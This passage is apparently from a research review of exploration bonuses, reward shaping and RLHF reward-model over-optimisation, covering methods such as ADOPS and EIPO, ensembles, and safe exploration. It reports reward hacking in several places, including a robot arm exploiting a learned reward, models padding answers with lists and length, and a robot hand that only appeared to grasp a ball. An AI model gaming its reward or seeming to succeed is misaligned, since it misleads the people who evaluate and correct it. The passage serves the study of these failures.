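The results for the ordinary bonus matched the calculation. The agent lost almost no steps in the first column and more than 20 in the other two, where it gains by stalling. GRM with a delay of 10 steps removed the loss. The agent also learned faster with GRM, reaching its final level after about 1.2 million steps in the last column, compared with 6.1 million with the ordinary bonus.

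The theorem covers all six PBIM and GRM rows, yet three of the six show complete failure, and normalised PBIM still wastes about 15 steps per episode. Forbes and colleagues say GRM with D = 1 failed because, when neighbouring squares give similar bonuses, each bonus nearly cancels the last one and leaves a small negative reward that is largest in the least explored areas. The agent would eventually unlearn the effect of this reward, but training ended first. Chance may have contributed to some of the failures, because the reported spread is across 16 parallel copies of the game, not across separately trained agents.

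The second test was Cliff Walking, where an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the shortest safe route takes 13 steps, for a total of 88. The agent doesn't need a bonus here, so the test shows only whether the bonus does harm. Forbes and colleagues used random network distillation and made its predictor learn very slowly to keep the bonus from fading, since any method would have passed if it had faded.

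Without a bonus, the agents found the best route after about 500 episodes. With the ordinary bonus, they took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and still did not settle on the best route. Normalised PBIM and GRM learned about as fast as agents with no bonus. But in the final tests over ten runs, only the agents without a bonus and both versions of GRM with D = 1 took the best route every time. On a longer cliff with 50 columns, where a bonus should have been more useful, the methods ended within about a step of each other.

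### Why PBIM failed in Montezuma's Revenge

PBIM divides the first bonus of an episode by γᴺ⁻¹. With a discount factor of 0.99, this makes it about 600 times larger in a 640-step episode, about 23,000 times larger at 1,000 steps, and more than 10¹⁹ times larger at 4,500 steps, the longest episode in the usual set-up for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The arithmetic is still correct because discounting shrinks the resulting penalty back to the size of the bonuses, but a neural network has to train on the undiscounted number.

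In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw corrections of this size when they tried PBIM on the game. The agent almost immediately put all its probability on one action, standing still, and never scored a point. The researchers ran each version of PBIM only once, but the cause is clear enough that more runs would probably have ended the same way.

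GRM with a short delay avoids the explosion, because dividing by γ once changes the bonus by only 1%. A delay of one step worked best of those tested, but over ten runs both versions of it scored significantly less than agents with the ordinary bonus. A short delay has the opposite weakness to PBIM's long delay, because the agent can soon learn that every bonus is followed by an equal loss. In a long game with rare rewards, it may learn this long before it scores any points.

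### ADOPS corrects only the bonuses that matter

PBIM and GRM make the total bonus independent of what the agent does, which is more than is needed to keep the best policy unchanged. For example, adding a bonus equal to the task reward would leave the best policy the same, even though that bonus depends entirely on the agent's actions. GRM can't express such a bonus and would cancel it.

ADOPS (Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping), the same group's 2025 remedy, changes a bonus only when it would reverse the task reward's ranking of actions. It estimates task and bonus values separately, as Burda and colleagues' agent does. For each action, ADOPS compares the expected task return with that of the agent's current policy. If the action's return is lower, ADOPS reduces the bonus where necessary to keep the action's combined value (task plus bonus) below the current policy's. Otherwise,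 it raises the bonus where necessary to keep the combined value from falling below the current policy's.

Suppose the current policy has an expected task return of 0.80 and an expected bonus of 0.30, for a total of 1.10. Going to look at the flickering screen has a task return of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.50, for a total of 1.20, so the bonus would make the worse action look better. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.10, which brings the total just below 1.10. If the screen's bonus were only 0.35, the total would be 1.05 and ADOPS would change nothing. If an action had a task return of 0.85 and a bonus of 0.10, ADOPS would add 0.15 to raise its total to 1.10.

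This method doesn't require episodes, and the bonus can depend on later actions. Its proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. The estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a variant that introduces the corrections gradually.

In tests on *Montezuma's Revenge* with 20 agents per version, ADOPS, ADOPES and a third version with half the usual bonus all scored higher on average than the ordinary bonus, and significantly higher than the older methods that preserve the best policy. Only ADOPES was significantly better than the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038), which is weak evidence because three versions were compared with it. The ordinary bonus had its standard weight of 1, and the version with half that weight learned faster than the others. Part of the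 gain may therefore come from a smaller bonus, which lowering the weight could also achieve.

### EIPO makes task reward a constraint

Chen and colleagues leave the bonus as it is and restrict the policy. Their method, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), looks for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that earn as much task reward as any policy can:

maximise J_sum(π) subject to J_task(π) = max J_task

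where J is the expected discounted return. Taken literally, this lets the bonus decide only between policies that are equally good at the task. Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, however, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the standard. The problem then becomes

min over α ≥ 0, max over π_mix, min over π_task of [J_α(π_mix) − α · J_task(π_task)]

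π_mix is the policy that receives the bonus and π_task the one that doesn't. J_α is the return when each step pays (1 + α) times the task reward plus the bonus. The number α is the price of falling behind. If π_mix earns less task reward than π_task, α rises and the task counts for more. With α at 0 the two rewards count equally, and with α at 4 the bonus has a fifth of the weight of the task reward. If π_mix earns more than π_task, α falls and the agent explores more.

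Training alternates between the two policies. To use less experience, EIPO estimates the return of one policy from the behaviour of the other, which works only while the two stay similar. In the world with the red dots, α fell until the agents found the goal, which took between half a million and a million frames, and then rose. EIPO did better there than training with the ordinary bonus or with no bonus.

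Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. For each pair of methods, they estimated the probability that one would score higher than the other. Random network distillation beat training without a bonus with a probability of 0.49, which is no better than chance. It raised scores on some games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and lowered them on others, such as *James Bond*. EIPO with the same bonus beat training without one with a probability of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67).

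The improvement came mostly from the games where a bonus does harm. Where the bonus helps, EIPO averaged a normalised score of 436 and the ordinary bonus averaged 385, but both confidence intervals run from about 100 to more than 750. Preliminary tests with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module were less consistent, so the settings for α may depend on the bonus.

Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO has no proof that the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. The constraint would guarantee the full task reward if the algorithm could solve the problem exactly, but in practice the algorithm compares π_mix with another partly trained policy. If neither has found the goal, both get no task reward and the constraint is satisfied.

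### Reducing the weight to zero

A simpler method is to gradually reduce the bonus weight to zero. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, which guarantees that its objective is correct. PIES (Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping), which Behboudian and colleagues proposed in 2022, works this way.

This doesn't restore the behaviour, because the agent starts the last phase with whatever habits the bonus gave it. An agent that has spent its training in front of the flickering screen would now earn nothing for watching, but it would also earn nothing for the first 19 steps towards the goal. If it had never reached the goal, it would have no reason to go there.

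In the experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents instead lost behaviour that scored points. Forbes and colleagues lowered the bonus's weight steadily so that it reached zero halfway through training, leaving the game's points as the only reward. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The cause is uncertain, but the game's points may have been too rare to sustain the long routes that the agents had learned with the bonus.

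Decay works better on games where the task reward is easier to find. In the Atari comparison, random network distillation did better overall with a falling bonus weight than with a constant one, though EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating the falling-weight version. EIPO does better partly because it can increase exploration again late in training. On *Carnival*, α fell near the end of training just as the score jumped.

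### What the guarantees cover

The broadest recent theory treats the agent's knowledge as part of the state. In this approach, which researchers call Bayes-adaptive, a state describes both where the agent is and what it has learned so far. Bahrpeyma summarises a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues, who apply the potential to the agent's whole history h:

γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

If the potential φ is bounded and never falls during training, the agent's best policy provably gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. The share of rooms visited so far in *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions, since it rises with each new room and can't exceed 1. Once the agent has seen every room, it gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them. By contrast, a count of the different images seen on a flickering screen could keep rising almost without limit. Ordinary novelty bonuses aren't written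 as differences in a potential, so they must be converted before this result applies.

For agents that learn how to learn across many tasks, Lidayan and colleagues prove the stronger result that a bonus preserves the best learning procedure if and only if it has the potential form.

Bahrpeyma also stresses that these theorems describe which policy is best, not how a neural network reaches it, and that they don't show that the added reward speeds up learning. In theory, adding a constant to a potential makes no difference, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks. Replay and value estimates that depend on other estimates add further complications, because when the reward changes, the values the network is trained to predict change too.

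The theory of added bonuses only partly covers learned rewards. Bahrpeyma classifies RLHF as reward replacement, because the learned reward takes the place of the task reward instead of adding to it. No theorem about added bonuses connects the learned reward with the original task. PBIM and GRM can still cancel a bonus added to a learned reward, even when new labels change that reward, because the cancellation doesn't involve the task reward. ADOPS and EIPO depend on estimates of the task return, which the agent has to relearn each time the reward changes.

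All the exact guarantees preserve the policy that is best under the supplied extrinsic reward, even if that reward contains errors. They apply only to agents that reach the optimum.

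## What if the learned reward itself is wrong?

An exploration bonus can worsen the harm from a wrong learned reward or help people correct the reward, depending mostly on whether they are still labelling. The bonus leads the agent to try behaviour that nobody has judged, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong and the agent can exploit its errors. But it also produces recordings of behaviour that the model wrongly rewards, which labellers can mark down.

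### A loophole with and without labellers

Suppose the robot arm has learned to pull the drawer open, which the reward model scores at 0.7, as people would. The reward model would give 0.9 to shaking the whole cabinet, because the drawer then slides much as it does in the clips that people liked, but people would rate the shaking at 0.1. Without an exploration bonus, the arm may never shake the cabinet, in which case the error does no harm.

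With a bonus, the arm tries shaking. If labelling has stopped, training favours shaking over pulling, and the true reward falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Setting the bonus weight to zero then doesn't help, because shaking now earns more learned reward than anything else the arm has tried. If labelling continues, people compare the shaking with a proper pull and prefer the pull. The reward model trains on their answers, and the arm goes back to pulling. Training against a frozen reward model can fail even without a bonus, as it did for the Atari agents that found loopholes.

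Continued labelling only corrects behaviour that labellers see. Suppose they compare 50 random pairs of clips per round, or 100 clips in total. If shaking appears in 5% of clips, the chance that they miss it in a round is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If it appears in 0.1% of clips, they miss it 90% of the time, and even after ten rounds there is a 37% chance that nobody has seen it. A bonus can help by making the arm repeat an unfamiliar trick often enough for it to appear in the sample.

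### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model keeps training against a fixed reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the true reward and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As the language model optimised a smaller model's score, the true reward rose at first and later fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

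For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, values chosen for illustration, the true score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5. At a d of 12.2 the whole gain is gone, and further training leaves the model worse than when it started.

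Gao and colleagues distinguish several kinds of error behind this curve, including noise in the learned reward. If the noise and the true reward vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This noise halves the apparent gain but never makes the true score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. A novelty bonus is likely to make this kind of error more common, because it rewards the agent for trying unfamiliar things.

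Their formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose training covers the distance in k equal stretches, and after each one except the last, people label new answers and the researchers retrain the reward model. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final true score increases by

b · d · log k

With a single reward model, the example has no gain left at a distance of 12.2. Retraining the model halfway splits that distance into two stretches of 6.1. Each adds about 1.7, for a total gain of 3.4. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail for very large k. In this calculation, fresh labels don't reduce the loss from plain noise.

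The curve can't directly predict the effect of a bonus. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move away from its starting point in directions that change neither the learned nor the true score. A bonus might produce a lot of such movement, so two agents at the same distance from the start could have very different true scores.

### More labels raise the limit slowly

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't remove over-optimisation, because the language model still has to generalise from a limited set of labels.

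How far training can safely go depends on the number of labels, and Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula comes from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the highest reward among that many random draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 10%.

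Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the highest true score closely. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the main finding that returns diminish steeply.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, an answer that appears in no comparison has the same expected reward as an average answer. A bonus that leads to such answers therefore brings no expected gain until someone labels them. The proof also assumes that pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't cover methods that use earlier labels to decide what to label next. Aouad and colleagues leave those methods, human labels and full policy training to future work.

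### Add the disagreement or subtract it?

Suppose three reward models score four behaviours as follows. The last two columns add or subtract half the standard deviation of the three scores.

| Behaviour | Scores | Average | Average plus half the deviation | Average minus half the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
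| C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Between A and B, adding the disagreement puts B ahead, 0.66 to 0.60, while subtracting it puts A ahead, 0.60 to 0.34. Trying B makes sense while people are still labelling, because their labels will show whether it is better than A. RUNE adds the disagreement for this reason.

The final policy is different because nobody will correct it. Choosing B then means accepting an average of 0.50 when A offers a dependable 0.60. Subtracting the disagreement also guards against overestimated scores, which become a bigger problem as the number of options grows. Training searches a huge number of behaviours for the highest score, and the behaviour it selects is often one whose score happens to be too high. Such errors are most likely where the reward models disagree.

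Now suppose that C is really worth 0.2 and all three models overrate it. Their disagreement is zero, so adding or subtracting it makes no difference, and the agent chooses C either way. If people are still labelling, they will at least see the agent choosing C. But if D is really worth 0.9 and all three models underrate it, the agent has no reason to try it under either rule, and labellers may never see it. A state-novelty bonus could still lead the agent to D, because it doesn't depend on the reward models.

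### Ensembles as a safeguard

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways of combining the scores of five reward models. One takes the lowest score. The other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). B in the table would score 0.1 under the first rule and 0.45 under the second if the multiple is 0.5, so both rules rank A higher.

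Their set-up followed that of Gao and colleagues, with a larger reward model in place of people. In half of the experiments they made 25% of the labels wrong, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels contained errors. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

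In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) came to a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference labels. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, for 25 per task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on answers like those in the training data, but disagreed much more on the answers that training favoured. Given 16 summaries, two reward models built on different language models chose different ones as the best more than half the time.

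Ensembles of reward models built from different language models worked better than ensembles built from one. In a summarization test that used human-written summaries as training examples, the reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model, rather than people, compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one language model, and 90% with an ensemble built from five.

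Even the most varied ensemble shared some errors, like those for behaviour C. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in one set of human preference data, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers contained lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

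Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend measures that account for how far an answer is from the labelled examples. State-novelty bonuses measure something similar, but they usually compare a state with the agent's own experience. After the agent has written a thousand lists, a list no longer counts as novel, even if no labeller has judged one. To find errors that all members share, a bonus would have to measure novelty against the labelled data.

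### How well does disagreement locate errors?

A bonus for disagreement is only useful if the reward models disagree where they are wrong. The evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result for selection by disagreement and compares it with Gleave and Irving's 2022 work. Gleave and Irving found that choosing what to label by an ensemble's uncertainty was no better than choosing at random, and that the uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' errors. They thought this was partly because all the members came from the same language model. Ibarz and colleagues had also dropped selection by disagreement on Atari, because it did no better than random selection and slowed the reward model's updates.

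The recent Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, in which the labeller saw the most disputed of 120 pairs, did find a benefit. It differed from the older work in many ways, including its ensemble design and its continuous updating of the language model, so it is unclear what made the difference. A shared starting point is still a plausible weakness. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that reduce the compute needed to measure disagreement by using one common network with several small output layers. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest, however, that such similar members will share more errors.

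*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes an alternative to ensembles, a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over rewards for each answer, from which one can calculate a single adjusted reward. This gives a more principled reason for the size of the penalty. It doesn't solve behaviour C, because a distribution fitted to the same labels can be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

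*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that first learn from a fixed set of data, with a strong pull towards the reference model, and then train online. It finds that a stronger pull in the first stage can increase reward hacking once online training starts, when the model produces answers unlike those in the earlier data, although developers usually assume it makes the second stage safer. This result doesn't count directly against subtracting uncertainty from the final policy's reward, which is a different step. But it does suggest that keeping a model close to familiar answers early on doesn't remove the need to correct the reward model on unfamiliar ones.

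### The experiment that would settle it

None of the studies described here adds an exploration bonus to a reward model with a known, lasting error and compares true performance with and without new labels, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. RUNE, SENIOR and CD-RLHF come closest, but the main tests of RUNE and SENIOR used correct labels that kept arriving during training, and the tests of CD-RLHF relied mainly on its own reward model to judge the results.

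Coste and colleagues' ensemble results are indirect evidence about what happens once labelling has stopped. With noisy labels, subtracting the reward models' disagreement from the reward prevented over-optimisation when choosing among many answers, but ignoring it did not. Adding the disagreement would probably have been worse, because it would have favoured the answers that the penalty ruled out. This inference applies to bonuses for reward uncertainty and is weak evidence about bonuses for state novelty.

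Researchers could test this directly with the set-up of Gao and colleagues. They could train a reward model on 5,000 comparisons from a larger model, then train language models against it with several bonus weights. The reward model would stay fixed in half of the runs and get fresh comparisons after every round in the other half. Both halves would need the same total number of comparisons, since any advantage of the second half might otherwise come from more data. If the account above is right, a larger bonus should lower the peak true score in the first half and raise it in the second, at least up to a point.

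### Harm that comes before the label

Continued labelling helps only if the agent's mistakes are reversible. A clip of a robot arm knocking over a vase is very informative, but people label it only after the vase has broken. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an ideal agent that is guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the environment it is actually in, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

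The theorem is about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. With probability 1, such an agent must eventually perform as well as possible from its current position in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The environment never restarts, but an agent in an inescapable trap still counts as optimal because no policy would do better from there.

The proof also needs Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly the maximum reward forever. If one did, the agent could recognise that nothing better was possible and stop exploring. If none does, some conceivable environment always fits everything seen so far but has an untried course of action that now leads to more reward. An agent that must do well in all such environments has to keep trying everything.

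Given these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible once the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. Suppose each dangerous experiment has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent then has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 experiments and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Destruction is certain unless these opportunities end, leaving the agent unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated because, for an advanced agent in the real world, this would mean a severe loss of ability.

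The theorem shows that an agent can't be guaranteed both to learn everything about a dangerous world through its own experiments and to avoid the dangers. This holds even if the reward is correct. But it doesn't mean that a robot with an exploration bonus is doomed. The theorem doesn't apply to RUNE, for example, because RUNE's bonus weight shrinks towards zero and nothing guarantees that its agent will do well in every computable environment.

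Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who already knows how to avoid disaster. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from the result. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker, though, because Mentee may never find anything better than what the mentor does.

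### Asking about imagined behaviour

The agent can also ask people about dangerous behaviour before it tries any. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). ReQueST trains a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses this model to construct imaginary sequences of behaviour. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels. The agent acts on the learned reward only after several rounds of labelling and training.

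ReQueST constructs four kinds of imaginary behaviour. One kind has the greatest disagreement between reward models, and another differs most from behaviour that people have already labelled. These correspond to the two kinds of exploration bonus, but here they select questions and never enter the agent's reward. The third kind has the highest predicted reward, which should expose overrated behaviour such as C. The fourth has the lowest, which gives the reward model more examples of danger. For each kind, the method maximises

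usefulness + λ · log(probability of the behaviour)

where a large λ keeps the imagined behaviour realistic. With a small λ the questions can be more informative, but people may be unable to tell what they are looking at.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and near the trap in the final test. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one in the final test. Agents whose questions covered only their real experience had never encountered the trap in training, and they failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour questions about imagined situations, and a program answered the questions in place of people.

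In these experiments, the agent first learned how the environment works by acting at random, which can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest training on recordings of experts acting safely instead.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried that with human contractors. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena and, in one version, to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained a model of the environment on the recordings. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching videos generated by this model and drawing curves to show how good each moment was. After the first 500 videos, the method generated 200 more with the highest or lowest predicted rewards, to expose errors in the reward model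 learned from these curves.

The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than that of a standard agent, which learned from the true reward through its own experience. Most of the remaining falls were the contractors' mistakes. Leaving out the recordings with falls didn't significantly change the final agent's safety, so the model didn't need examples of accidents to avoid them. However, people had to spend far more time exploring than judging, and an arena with a few apples is much easier to model than a kitchen.

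### Measuring what people wanted

A high learned reward can't show that the agent did what people wanted, because training raised that number directly. Another reward model trained on the same labels is only a slightly better check. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained models with both a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences and a general language model that wasn't trained on them. The general model's judgements revealed more reward hacking, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the errors of the reward model used in training.

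A fair test needs new judgements from people who did not supply the training labels. They should compare the finished agent with one trained without a bonus but with the same number of labels and the same amount of practice. They should not know which agent is which. The bonus should not count towards the score. If the agent can run with different bonus weights, as the one in *Never Give Up* can, the test should use a weight of zero.

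With 50 human comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points, so CD-RLHF's 27 wins to 23 is compatible with either a clear improvement or a clear decline. With 400 comparisons, the margin is about 5 points. A random sample can still miss rare loopholes, so the test should include a separate set of the behaviours that the reward model scores highest. People's judgements of these show whether the model overrates them. Researchers also need to count harm during training separately, because an agent that is safe once trained may have done a good deal of damage while learning.

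People's judgements can differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues distinguish a reward model's errors in predicting labels from errors in the labels themselves, and their experiments measure only the prediction errors. They give the example of a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. New judges watching the same video would make the same mistake as the original labellers, so they need more information, such as a second camera angle or a measurement of whether the ball leaves the table.

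The apple experiment shows a subtler version of the problem. As instructed, the contractor drew higher curves as the agent came closer to an apple. An agent that followed those curves perfectly would have walked up to an apple and stood there, because eating it would have made the reward disappear. Rahtz and colleagues noticed this and added a reward of 100 for when a nearby apple vanished. Judges comparing two-second clips might have preferred the agent that stayed beside its apple, since they would have needed to watch the whole episode to see that it never ate one.
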